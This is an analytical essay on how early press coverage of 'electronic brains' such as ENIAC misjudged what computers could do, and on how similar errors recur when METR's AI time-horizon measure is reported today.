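# How press coverage of "electronic brains" misjudged early computers, and which errors recur with AI today

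## What "electronic brains" were, and how to judge whether coverage was wrong

From about 1946 into the 1960s, the popular press called computers "electronic brains", or variants such as "giant brains" and "robot brains". The machines were huge, rare and expensive, and most people knew them only from newspapers, magazines and, later, television. Reporters often credited computers with abilities the machines lacked, and sometimes dismissed abilities the machines already had or would soon gain. The press now covers AI systems whose abilities change from month to month, and some of its mistakes look similar. To judge whether they are the same mistakes, we first need to know what the early machines did.

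### Inside the machines

*Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (Berkeley, 1949), the first popular book on computers, compared a computer to a railway line with four stations: input, storage, a computing station and output. A control tower opens and shuts the gates between them. Two numbers and an order, such as "add", arrive at the computing station, and a third number leaves. Berkeley was a former insurance executive who had spent ten months in Harvard's computing laboratory.

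Storage, or memory, meant a physical arrangement that stayed the same until something changed it. In the Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical calculator of 1944, each decimal digit was the position of a small device that could rest in any of ten places. Turning it three steps added three. The University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, for the US Army. It did the same job with vacuum tubes that switched on and off, which made it much faster.

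People wrote the instructions, and the Mark I read them from a paper tape. Each row of holes stood for one order to take a number out of one register, put it into another, and perform a given operation. One row that Berkeley decodes made the machine add the number in counter 7 to the number in counter 6 and move on to the next row. A useful calculation required a very long series of such rows.

The last feature is branching, in which a result determines the next step. A Bell Laboratories calculator could test whether a number was bigger than 3, then follow one procedure if it was and another if it was smaller. Whoever prepared the problem had worked out both procedures beforehand. Branching gave the machines much of their flexibility, and it is the feature that most easily looks like judgement.

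How useful ENIAC's speed was depended heavily on the job. *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961), an Army history, reports that a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to compute the path of a shell in flight for 60 seconds, while ENIAC needed 30 seconds, making it 2,400 times faster. But preparing ENIAC for a new kind of problem took weeks, because operators had to plug in cables, set switches and then check everything. If the preparation took two forty-hour weeks, the person with the desk calculator could have finished four trajectories before ENIAC started its first. ENIAC was worth using when the Army wanted hundreds of similar trajectories, because it needed very little rewiring from one to the next.

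Berkeley reported that in a typical working week ENIAC did as much work as 500 people with desk calculators, which is less than its raw speed would suggest. The output and speed figures cover different mixes of work, so they are not strictly comparable, but set-up mistakes, breakdowns and slow punched-card equipment presumably explain much of the difference.

ENIAC stopped needing weeks of cabling for each new program in the spring of 1948. *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) describes how a team wired the machine once to carry out a fixed set of basic orders, after which operators entered each new program as digits on banks of dials. Most later machines were stored-program computers in the full sense, meaning they kept instructions in the same memory as data. People still had to work out new instructions for each new task, but they no longer had to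 rewire the machine.

The Census Bureau used UNIVAC I, which the designers of ENIAC built for civilian use, for part of the 1950 US census, according to the bureau's *UNIVAC I*. The new machine was only twice as fast as the electromechanical tabulators it replaced, according to the bureau's *Tabulation and Processing*. So computers of the same generation could be thousands of times faster than a person at one task and twice as fast as existing equipment at another, and a newspaper could report either figure.

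Very few readers could check the coverage for themselves, because the computers were rare and expensive. The Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Computer History* counts 46 UNIVAC I sales, at more than a million dollars each. IBM made 19 units of the 701 and rented them for about $16,000 a month, according to Columbia University's *The IBM 701 Defense Calculator*. IBM's own history lists rocket engines and aerodynamics among the 701's uses.

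The perceptron and ELIZA came later and belong to a different line of work. The perceptron was a learning machine by the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and an ancestor of today's neural networks. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* (2026) describes the room-sized version, with its grid of 400 light sensors, but the first demonstration was a simulation on an ordinary IBM computer, according to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*. ELIZA was a conversation program. Its creator, Weizenbaum (1966), explained it step by step in *ELIZA* so that readers would stop being dazzled by it, and wrote that few programs ever needed such an explanation more.

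| Machine or program | Date | What it could do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Mark I | 1944 | Store 72 numbers of 23 digits and do about three additions a second, following a punched tape | Berkeley |
| ENIAC | 1946 | Do 5,000 additions a second, while storing only twenty 10-digit numbers | Berkeley; Weik |
| UNIVAC I | 1951 | Tabulate 4,000 census items a minute | Census Bureau |
| IBM 701 | 1952 | Do more than 16,000 additions or 2,000 multiplications a second on a wide range of scientific problems | IBM |
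| Perceptron | 1958 | Learn to sort simple images into two groups from right-or-wrong feedback | Smithsonian magazine |
| ELIZA | 1966 | Reply to typed sentences by spotting keywords and filling in stock phrases | Weizenbaum |

### Taking a claim apart

A capability misperception is a gap between what people believe a machine can do and what it can do, or will soon be able to do. It runs in two directions. Overestimation means believing that a machine can do more than it can, and underestimation means believing that it can do less. "Hype" covers only the first, and it is vague even about that, because a single sentence about a machine usually makes several claims at once. Four questions separate them:

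- What did the machine do in the test? Printed results or a careful witness can settle this.
- How widely does the ability extend? Only new cases, preferably ones the builders did not choose, can show it.
- How much human help did it need? This includes work before the test and checking afterwards, which visitors to a demonstration rarely see.
- What does the speaker forecast? Nobody can mark this right or wrong on the day, and a forecast without a date may never become checkable.

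In a made-up example, a newspaper runs the headline "Electronic Brain Designs Wing in an Hour, Will Replace Engineers by 1960". Engineers had drawn the wing, and two mathematicians had spent six weeks turning the airflow equations into steps of arithmetic. The computer then did in an hour a calculation that would have taken a roomful of people months.

The headline's figure of one hour is accurate and impressive. "Designs" is false, since the engineers chose the shape and the computer calculated the air pressure on it. The same instructions would work for other wings at other speeds, but they could not account for any effect that the mathematicians had left out of the equations. The headline also omits the six weeks of preparation. Its forecast had not come true by the date it gave, although a milder forecast, that computers would take over most of the calculation in aircraft design, would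 have been largely correct.

An editor who replied that the machine "only does sums" would also have been wrong, because this underestimates what a machine can do with sums. By doing enough of them in the right order, it can calculate the airflow over a wing.

### The machine of the day and the machine to come

Mistakes about existing computers need to be judged separately from mistakes about future ones, because a writer can make one without the other. Berkeley, for example, was more careful than his title suggests, and described existing machines separately before making his forecast. He listed twelve things that mechanical brains could do and four that none of them could: think intuitively, make bright guesses, determine all their own instructions, and perceive and interpret complex situations outside themselves.

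Even so, Berkeley's list of existing abilities included "Make sure the answer is right". This fairly described the Bell Laboratories calculator, which checked each step before going on to the next, but not ENIAC. Berkeley warns in his chapter on ENIAC that the machine had no built-in guarantee of correct results, and that running a problem twice would prove consistency at most. He made an overestimate of breadth by crediting a whole class of machines with a feature of one of them, even though he knew the correct facts.

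Berkeley's forecast did better. He saw good reason to believe that machines would eventually do most, if not all, of the four missing things, and systems that interpret photographs and spoken requests are now ordinary. He also thought that "in a few years" there would probably be machines that could quickly locate material in libraries for people. Search engines now do much of that, but they arrived decades later than a reader in 1949 would have expected, and the date would have mattered most to anyone planning a library around his forecast.

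A forecast with vague timing is also hard to prove wrong. In *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore (2017) studied how two science magazines presented AI between 1950 and 1975 and found that writers regularly presented current shortcomings as progress still to come. A machine's failure at a task then became a reason to expect success later. That may be reasonable if the writer says what has to improve and by when. Otherwise the forecast can't be checked, and the most one can say is that readers couldn't tell from the report whether a shortcoming was permanent or temporary.

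### What old clippings can establish

Historians writing in English quote mostly American and British publications, which give little idea of how newspapers elsewhere described computers, even though Australia had a working machine, CSIRAC, in 1949, according to the Computer History Museum. Natale and Ballatore's study has the same limit. They closely read about 100 articles each from one American magazine, *Scientific American*, and one British one, *New Scientist*. Both magazines were aimed at scientists and engineers, so the articles are better evidence of what experts told educated readers than of what families read in daily newspapers.

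That sample does help with the question of blame. C. Dianne Martin had argued in 1993, from opinion polls and newspaper articles, that journalists exaggerated what computers could do while computer scientists tried to correct them. Natale and Ballatore found leading researchers promoting the idea of a thinking machine under their own names. Some wrong newspaper stories were therefore probably accurate reports of what a scientist had said. (Whether any of this coverage shaped what the public believed is a separate question, and a harder one.)

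Selection also biases the record. *Conjoined Twins*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, points out that textbooks repeated the same anecdotes about early AI programs for generations, although the techniques worked only in very specific situations. Histories of press coverage can be selective in a similar way. Later accounts quote a headline about a robot brain but leave out a paragraph explaining that a computer would speed up the calculation of the Army's firing tables, because that turned out to be true and now sounds obvious. Hindsight also makes lucky forecasts look wise, and people forget how many similar forecasts were wrong.

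Famous clippings can therefore show that a particular error occurred, and often how it came about, but not how common it was. Measuring that would require a sample of ordinary coverage, including dull stories, which is very different from the set of cases that historians retell.

### What frontier models can do in December 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Current public examples include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. These models write software, answer questions on most subjects and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The evaluation group METR tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has since grown many times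 longer. In mathematics, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and newer models now work on research problems. A model that can solve a hard problem may still produce a false statement worded as if it were certain. People still choose most of the tasks and check much of the work.

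## Speed reported as intelligence: the ENIAC announcement of 1946

When the US Army and the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering made ENIAC public in February 1946, newspapers mostly reported its most impressive quality, its speed, correctly. But many wrongly concluded from the speed that the machine could think, and told their readers so. Reporters, headline writers and the Army all contributed to the exaggeration.

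### The announcement

The War Department (1946) dated its main press release January 30. It told newspapers to hold the story until Saturday, February 16, and radio stations until 7 p.m. the evening before. Papers across the country ran the story on Friday the 15th, so either the department moved the date or editors ignored it.

Accounts disagree about the dates of the press conference and the dedication. Martin's study of the headlines, *ENIAC* (1995), puts the press conference on "Saturday, February 14", but that day was a Thursday. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on February 16th* dates the dedication to the 16th, the date printed on the release. But *Supercalculator gives answers in minutes to problems scientists work on for months* (1946), published in The Pittsburgh Press on the 15th, put the dedication on that day. It also described a "first public showing" in the past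 tense, so journalists had probably seen the machine earlier. Old Photo Gallery, a picture website, is a weak source, but its date of February 1 for the press conference fits a release prepared on January 30.

Most likely, ENIAC was shown to the press at the start of February and dedicated on the evening of Friday, February 15. Time reported that about fifty scientists and mathematicians ate filet mignon, sat through half a dozen speeches and then walked three blocks to see the "mechanical brain".

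The mathematician Arthur Burks ran the demonstration for reporters, and Martin quotes his account from a 1974 talk. Burks told them that ENIAC would add 5,000 numbers, and pushed a button. It finished in one second, before the reporters had looked up. Then he had it compute the path of a shell that took 30 seconds to reach its target. ENIAC needed 20 seconds. Burks said that the same job took a person three days, or 30 minutes with a differential analyser, a machine that solved such equations with turning shafts and wheels.

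### What the 20 seconds left out

Before Burks pushed the button, somebody had set the switches and connected the cables for that calculation. To see how much this setup matters, suppose again that it takes two forty-hour weeks, that "three days" means three eight-hour working days, and that ENIAC moves from one trajectory to the next without delay.

| | One trajectory | 1,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
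| One person with a desk calculator | 24 hours | 24,000 hours |
| ENIAC, calculation only | 20 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| ENIAC, including set-up | 80 hours | 85.6 hours |
| ENIAC's advantage, calculation only | 4,320 times faster | 4,320 times faster |
| ENIAC's advantage, including set-up | 3.3 times slower | 280 times faster |

The person finishes one trajectory seven working days before ENIAC does, but would take about twelve years to finish a thousand, which ENIAC would finish in eleven working days. The differential analyser would take 500 hours to calculate the thousand, not counting its own set-up, so ENIAC is about six times as fast for that job, compared with the 90 times that the demonstration suggested.

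The Army did need this many trajectories. A history that Martin quotes gives two to four thousand for each combination of gun and shell. On the same assumptions, ENIAC would have been between 530 and 940 times faster than a person at that job, so the Army had good reason to be excited. But a reader who imagined giving the machine a new question and getting the answer in 20 seconds misunderstood what it was good for.

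The Army gave readers little help in judging how long it took to prepare a problem for ENIAC. A second release, the War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946), listed the steps. A scientist first wrote equations for the problem, then broke them down into additions, multiplications and other basic operations, along with transfers between the machine's units. Finally, somebody set the switches and made the connections. The release said this last step took "a small amount of time", and readers who relied on that phrase would not have known that preparing a problem could take weeks.

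### What the headlines did with it

Martin studied 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. The clippings are among the court documents from a later lawsuit between Sperry Rand and Honeywell, held at the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware. She mostly analysed headlines, since casual readers may see nothing else, and sorted their nouns, adjectives and verbs. The recurring nouns for ENIAC were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and the recurring qualities were fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious.

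Her examples of the brain metaphor include "Magic Brain Spurs Science and Technology", from the New York World-Telegram. The Christian Science Monitor used the phrase "Lightning Robot Computer", and the magazine Pathfinder used "Mechanical Quiz Kid". The Los Alamos Times portrayed ENIAC as infallible, describing it as calculating without any of the mistakes a person might make, although nothing built into the machine guaranteed a correct answer.

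The Philadelphia Evening Bulletin presented ENIAC's speed as intelligence in its headline "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein". ENIAC did arithmetic faster than Einstein, but the word "thinks" turned a comparison of arithmetic into a comparison of minds. The Washington Post made a smaller error with "5000 Problems A Second Easy for Calculator". ENIAC did 5,000 additions a second, but one problem of the kind the Army cared about had just taken it 20 seconds.

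The most popular figure came from the main release, in which the War Department said that ENIAC's first problem would have taken trained people 100 man-years and that the machine had completed it in two weeks. Electronic computing took two hours of that time, and the rest was spent reviewing results and on "details of operation". Five of the headlines that Martin reprints gave the hundred years and the two hours but left out the two weeks. A hundred man-years is roughly 200,000 working hours, so the headlines implied that ENIAC was 100,000 times faster. Counting two forty-hour weeks instead of two hours reduces the speed-up to about 2,500 times. Readers couldn't check the hundred-year estimate because, as Martin explains, ENIAC's first job was a secret calculation on the feasibility of the hydrogen bomb.

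The release described ENIAC as 1,000 times faster than the most advanced general-purpose calculator before it. The Boston Post took this to mean the machine at Harvard, which managed about three additions a second, so the claim was, if anything, an understatement. The Philadelphia Record's "Work of 20,000 Persons" looks exaggerated next to Berkeley's later figure of 500.

Martin's study shows that these images were used, but not how common they were. She gives no totals for her categories, and her lists contain examples chosen to illustrate them. Some of the examples fit their categories badly. The Baltimore Sun's "'Brain Child' of Hopkins Man" was about Mauchly's idea and did not call the machine a brain, and the Los Alamos Times's "Atom-Conscious" reads like a pun. Of the 36 printed headlines in her lists, nine call ENIAC a brain and 21 mention its speed.

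There was also more sober coverage than she allows. She singles out two articles as straightforward, one in Scientific American and one in Nature by the British physicist Douglas Hartree, who soon afterwards objected in print to the term "electronic brain". But the New York Times headline "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering" was also accurate, and it was hedged. The New Zealand Press Association's *Mathematical Marvel* had the plain subheading "Computations at High Speed".

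### Where the cautions went

Both releases clearly stated ENIAC's limits. The War Department wrote that the machine "cannot do creative thinking", that experiments would still be necessary, and that mathematicians, physicists and engineers would be needed more than ever to analyse problems and set it up. The second release said "the important fact to be remembered" was that ENIAC did not replace creative thought.

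Some of this appeared in the articles. Under a headline about an Army "Robot Brain", the New York Journal-American reported the department's warning and added that minds like Einstein's were still necessary. The Baltimore Sun said that Mauchly, "quiet, businesslike, affable", had taken pains to explain that the calculator did not replace original human thinking. The explanation it printed matches the press release word for word, so the reporter may have attributed the department's sentence to Mauchly. The Pittsburgh Press carried the same sentence near the bottom of its story. The N.Z. Press Association left it out, and mentioned the two hours but not the two weeks.

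Only one of the February headlines in Martin's lists mentions a limit on what ENIAC could do, the New York Post's joke that it wouldn't look after the baby yet. But in April, the Washington News reported that the "Super-Brain" had one limitation, its inability to think.

Even readers who finished the articles learned little about the limits that mattered. The Pittsburgh Press ended its story with three limits that the Army supposedly admitted: ENIAC couldn't tell when the federal budget would balance, couldn't work out your income tax and wasn't practical for Junior's homework. ENIAC could have done the arithmetic for a tax return, but preparing the machine would have taken far longer than filling in the form. The story also mentioned that only "about 10 men" could use ENIAC, though a group of women did much of the programming.

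Mauchly was much clearer in private. In October 1946 a high-school student wrote to ask him about doing an algebra problem on a computer. In a letter Martin found, he answered that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic". A person had to work out which arithmetic to do, and might need a good deal of algebra to do so. Bigger and faster machines therefore made it more important to train students in mathematics, whereas the Philadelphia Record had told children eight months earlier to tear up their books because ENIAC was going to end math.

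### How much of the exaggeration was official

The War Department itself called ENIAC a "mathematical robot" in the third paragraph of its release, and the Youngstown Vindicator put the phrase in a headline. The department also made the largest false promise, writing that the machine would make accurate long-range weather predictions possible and could determine the weather at any spot in an area almost instantly once certain data were known.

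The Pittsburgh Press went further, telling readers that experts already had an equation that could forecast the weather "almost perfectly" and at long range, and only needed ENIAC to solve it before the weather had come and gone. The paper attributed the claim about ENIAC's speed to Army experts, but it's impossible to tell now whether an officer said all of this or the reporter embellished it. ENIAC was later used for weather forecasting, but exact long-range forecasts are still impossible because small errors in the measurements grow until they make the forecast useless.

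The Army and the Moore School had reasons to promise a lot. Martin describes the press conference as a reply to prominent scientists who had considered ENIAC a waste of government money, and a way to win public support for spending on its successor, the EDVAC. OUPblog's *This Day in World History* likewise treats favourable coverage as the purpose of the event. Both accounts are inferences about motive, but the press release reads as if it was written to attract customers. It listed the kinds of manufacturers that had shown interest and said that savings on design work would "easily cover the initial investment".

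The inventors also had something at stake. According to the Computer History Museum, Eckert and Mauchly resigned from the Moore School six weeks after the dedication because they would not give up their patent rights to the EDVAC. Eckert, whose predictions were no more restrained than the Army's, told reporters that ENIAC would readily solve problems that people thought impossible because they required a lifetime of study.

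Neither release called ENIAC a brain, though, and both denied that it could think creatively. As far as the documents show, journalists introduced the idea that it had a mind. The officials did exaggerate what the machine would be useful for and how easily people could use it. So Martin is right that the builders tried to restrain the press about thinking, but journalists' claims about weather and convenience repeated what officials had told them.

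### A 27-hour task, half the time

METR's time horizon, today's most quoted measure of AI progress, also compares machines with people in units of time, and people misread it in a similar way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works. Staff assemble more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can check. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then gets six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person, and reads off where the curve crosses 50%. One way to write such a curve is

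p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours and b is 1, a value picked here to keep the arithmetic easy. It would then succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person just under seven hours, and on 25% of tasks that take 81 hours.

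*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on November 20 that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

This measure refers to how long a task takes a person, but it is commonly mistaken for the time a model can work unaided. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* introduced the measure as "how long AI can work autonomously", and described an earlier five-hour result as "a workday, minus lunch". METR rejects this reading outright, and notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model five times faster would spend less than five and a half hours on a task that takes a person 27 hours.

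The qualifier "half the time" is just as easy to omit. Faisal (2026) left it out of the headline *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, though the headline did add that AI "Still Fails the Judgment Test". Running the model again after a failure won't always help, either. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

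Other writers treat the measure as one of general ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The length of the tasks AI could complete had doubled, which is not the same as its ability doubling. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

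The measure also covers a narrow range of work. One of its main creators, writing for METR (2026) in January, reported that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. One Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. In the November update, the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

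In its January note, METR warns that a horizon of a given number of hours does not mean people can hand over every shorter task, because some work is only worth automating if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR adds that the human completion times it uses come from people new to the project, who are slower than an experienced employee would be.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap with internal data from two AI companies. At 80% success, the task lengths estimated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam derived those estimates from a different index of model ability, so the multiples are rough, but they are still too large to ignore if the chart is read as a forecast of office work.

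The exact number of hours is uncertain too. In a separate January update, METR (2026) reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put 27 hours anywhere from 12 to 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the pace of improvement is much better established than the length of the horizon.

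The comparison with 1946 has limits. METR doesn't sell the models it tests, and it publishes its cautions beside the chart, whereas the War Department told reporters that ENIAC took little time to set up. The time horizon is also better evidence of other abilities than ENIAC's speed was. Fast addition was evidence only that a machine could calculate, but METR found similar exponential growth in several other kinds of task, starting from different levels.

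Dismissing the chart because it was misused would also have been a mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, a new model's horizon was estimated at around 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra didn't take that figure literally, but less than two months after making her software engineering forecasts, she judged them "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

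## Human qualities read into the machine: the word "brain" and the ELIZA program

The reporters who called ENIAC a brain were using an existing comparison, which several of the scientists who built computers also used. Others thought it badly misled the public. The two sides argued about it in British newspapers, lectures and radio talks for most of the next ten years, when computers did little except print numbers. In 1966 the ELIZA program replied to people in typed sentences, and some of them saw a mind in it without being prompted by the press.

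### An old habit

Aristotle Tympas, a historian of technology at the University of Athens, studied calculating devices from before the electronic computer and found that people had credited every kind with intelligence. They habitually called even the slide rule "brainy". He thinks this is why the word "brain" caught on easily and why few people objected when newspapers presented computers as thinking machines after the war.

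His most vivid example comes from the Atlanta Journal of July 1948. Steel power lines in India had rusted and fallen during the war because paint was scarce, and a power company needed to send the same amount of electricity over the remaining lines. It took the problem to the "electromechanical brain" at Georgia Tech, which the newspaper said had "thought out" similar problems from Florida to Pennsylvania. The machine was a network analyser, on which engineers set up a small electrical model of a power grid and measured the current.

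Network analysers were older than ENIAC, but this article appeared after newspapers had been calling ENIAC a brain for more than two years, so the reporter may have borrowed the word. The clipping shows how loosely people used it. The claim that people called machines brains before ENIAC depends on the rest of Tympas's research.

Reporters could also turn an ordinary measurement into a measure of intelligence. The South China Morning Post's *Slice of Life*, a column of old news, recalls a 1947 story about a British "brain" that was supposedly 25 times smarter than its smartest American counterpart. The machine was EDSAC, then under construction at Cambridge. The figure evidently came from storage capacity, which doesn't measure intelligence: EDSAC would hold 500 numbers, and ENIAC held 20. Maurice Wilkes, the head of the project, did not temper the reporter's enthusiasm. He said that EDSAC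 might even solve philosophical problems "too difficult for us" and that it was nearly finished, though it didn't run until May 1949.

Berkeley made the most careful case for the label in *Giant Brains*. He defined thinking by behaviour, arguing that nobody could yet define it by what happens inside a brain because nobody could explain how nerve cells add 2 and 3. By his definition, a person is thinking when they add 12 and 8, read a signpost at a fork in the road and pick a direction, or look up 305 Main Street on a map of Kalamazoo. Machines could add, choose a procedure by comparing two numbers, and search a stored list of city blocks for an address, so he concluded that a machine can think.

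The conclusion follows from the definition, but it is very weak, because one of Berkeley's own examples of a machine doing what we call thinking is an ordinary office adding machine. A reader who saw "Machines That Think" on the cover would have expected something much closer to a person.

Berkeley also defended using words like "memory" for "capacity to store information". He said that it made the subject vivid, just as cartoonists draw a political party as an elephant. Everyone who sees the cartoon knows not to take it literally, but most readers in 1949 had never seen a computer and couldn't tell which parts of the brain comparison to ignore.

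*The Thinking Machine*, Time's cover story of January 1950, mixed human comparisons with accurate explanation on a single page. The writer said that the Mark III at Harvard looked "as spruce and shipshape as a naval officer" and roared "louder than an admiral", and that the machines spoke and understood a language of their own. But the writer also explained binary numbers correctly and noted that mathematicians usually needed much longer to prepare a problem than the machine needed to solve it, a point the Army had played down four years earlier. Most readers surely remembered the comparison to an admiral, but colourful language did not always mean bad reporting.

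### Mountbatten, Hartree and the newspapers

On October 31, 1946, Admiral Lord Mountbatten told some 450 radio engineers and their guests at the Savoy Hotel in London that the stage was set for "the Electronic Brain". The phrase suggests more than he described in the full speech, which the British Institution of Radio Engineers (1946) printed in its journal. He had in mind the part of the human brain that controls breathing, walking and balance. An electronic version would take in information about machinery and keep the machinery running according to general directions from people. This describes quite well the automatic control that factories and aircraft now depend on.

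But Mountbatten insisted twice that the machine would provide an "intelligent" link between information and action. His example was ENIAC, which didn't control any machinery. He also said designers were giving new machines the "hitherto human prerogatives of choice and judgment", and that one of them could play "a rather mediocre game of chess".

Four days after the speech, the Christchurch newspaper Press in New Zealand ran a short account of it, *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946). The account kept Mountbatten's claims about choice, judgment and chess but dropped the words "rather mediocre", so readers had no hint that the machine would be a weak player. Mountbatten's original forecast was a good one, since the first chess programs did play badly.

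Douglas Hartree, the physicist who had written the sober account of ENIAC in Nature, objected to the term "electronic brain" in a letter to The Times on November 7. In a later summary of his complaint, quoted in Gonçalves's history of the dispute, *Can machines think?*, Hartree said the term would suggest to the layman that the equipment could "think for itself", when the designer and the operator had to do all the thinking beforehand.

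Hartree's argument is about what readers will infer, so it holds even if the comparison has some merit for specialists. The ENIAC headlines had already proved him right. He was also right about the machines of his day, but he kept an open mind about later ones. In 1949 he called it a "stimulating and exciting question" whether someone could build equipment that learned.

He damaged his case in a Daily Telegraph interview, published the same day as his letter, by saying that the fashion for decrying human reason led "straight to Nazism". The mathematician Alan Turing, who was designing a computer called the ACE at the National Physical Laboratory, told the same newspaper that in about 30 years people might be able to question the machine as easily as they question each other. Computers did gain roughly that ability, but about 45 years later than he predicted.

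Hartree himself found it hard to avoid describing computers in human terms. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016) examines transcripts of BBC radio talks from the decade after the war. In December 1946, Hartree told listeners that branching gave a computer what it was "not unfair to call a limited amount of judgement", which is very close to what Mountbatten had said. A month earlier Sir Charles Darwin, who ran the National Physical Laboratory and was the grandson of the biologist, had promised that the ACE would "correspond to a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines. His evidence was that the ACE could do one thing if a result was greater than 7 and another if it wasn't. Darwin spoke two days after Hartree's letter appeared, so the press could hardly be expected to drop the comparison.

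### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's reply

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, by then Turing's colleague at the University of Manchester, set a much harder standard. In *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons on June 9, 1949, he refused to accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. The Times reported the lecture the next day under the headline "No mind for mechanical man", and asked Manchester for a response.

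Turing told the newspaper that he saw no reason why a machine shouldn't eventually compete with people in any intellectual field. He didn't rule out sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair because a machine's sonnet would be "better appreciated by another machine". The British Medical Journal supposed he was joking.

Jefferson's best point, made in passing, was that a machine could "artificially signal" pleasure at its successes, which he called "an easy contrivance", but could not feel it. He was right that the signal is easy to produce. A programmer can make any computer print "I am delighted", so the printed words are not evidence of whether the computer feels delight.

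But Jefferson tied the ability to write a sonnet to the experience of emotion. Language models now write competent sonnets on request, and it is still unsettled whether they feel anything. His lecture was a very poor guide to what machines would be able to write, though his doubt about their feelings is as reasonable now as it was then.

Turing answered him in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. He pointed out that nobody can directly observe another person's thoughts, but examiners still find out by asking questions whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". He proposed questioning a machine in the same way, and imagined one defending the choice of words in its own sonnet. In his "imitation game", an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and has to decide which is which.

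Before Turing chose conversation as his test, he had used chess as his example of machine intelligence for years. In 1948 he had judged that learning languages would be the most impressive field, "since it is the most human of these activities", but too difficult to start with. Gonçalves argues that two critics changed Turing's mind. At a Manchester seminar in October 1949, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess as something a machine could do because people can spell out its rules. Jefferson had named speech as the clearest difference between people and animals. Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered the 1950 paper as propaganda, which Turing enjoyed writing and finished quickly, meant to persuade people to take intelligent machines seriously. Conversation was well suited to persuading people, which turned out to be its weakness as a test.

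Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. If he meant binary digits, that is 125 megabytes. Home computers had passed that by 2000, but no program could yet play the game that well. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) publishes an archived letter from about June 1951 in which he allowed for this, writing that perhaps there would be enough capacity but people "just won't find an appropriate programme". In the same letter he predicted that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what a machine and a brain can do would fail. A thinking machine, if one came, would be "another species of the thinking genus" rather than an artificial man.

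### Was the comparison useful?

In May 1951 Turing defended the word "brain" for computers on the radio. He said most scientists probably thought it "a mere newspaper stunt", but he considered it "not altogether unreasonable". He was talking about what computers might do with the right program. Jones found no speaker in these years who seriously claimed that existing machines were like brains.

Donald MacKay, a physicist who worked on analogue computers, argued the opposite in June 1950. He explained binary numbers and computer storage to show how elementary the machine's operations were, and concluded that it only appeared to think. Jones points out that this argument was flawed because nobody knew how the brain worked, and a similar description of nerve cells might have made human thought look just as unlikely.

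The zoologist J. Z. Young made the strongest case that comparing brains with computers was useful, in the BBC's Reith Lectures at the end of 1950. Young studied octopuses and wanted to know what made them steer towards a crab but away from a shark. He thought the newest calculating machines came close to making such decisions and could give biologists hints about how animals made them. He also argued that no one could fully understand a body by dividing it into smaller and smaller parts, because what mattered was how the parts were organised. If he was right, we can learn very little about what a computer could do as a whole from the fact that it handles only ones and zeros.

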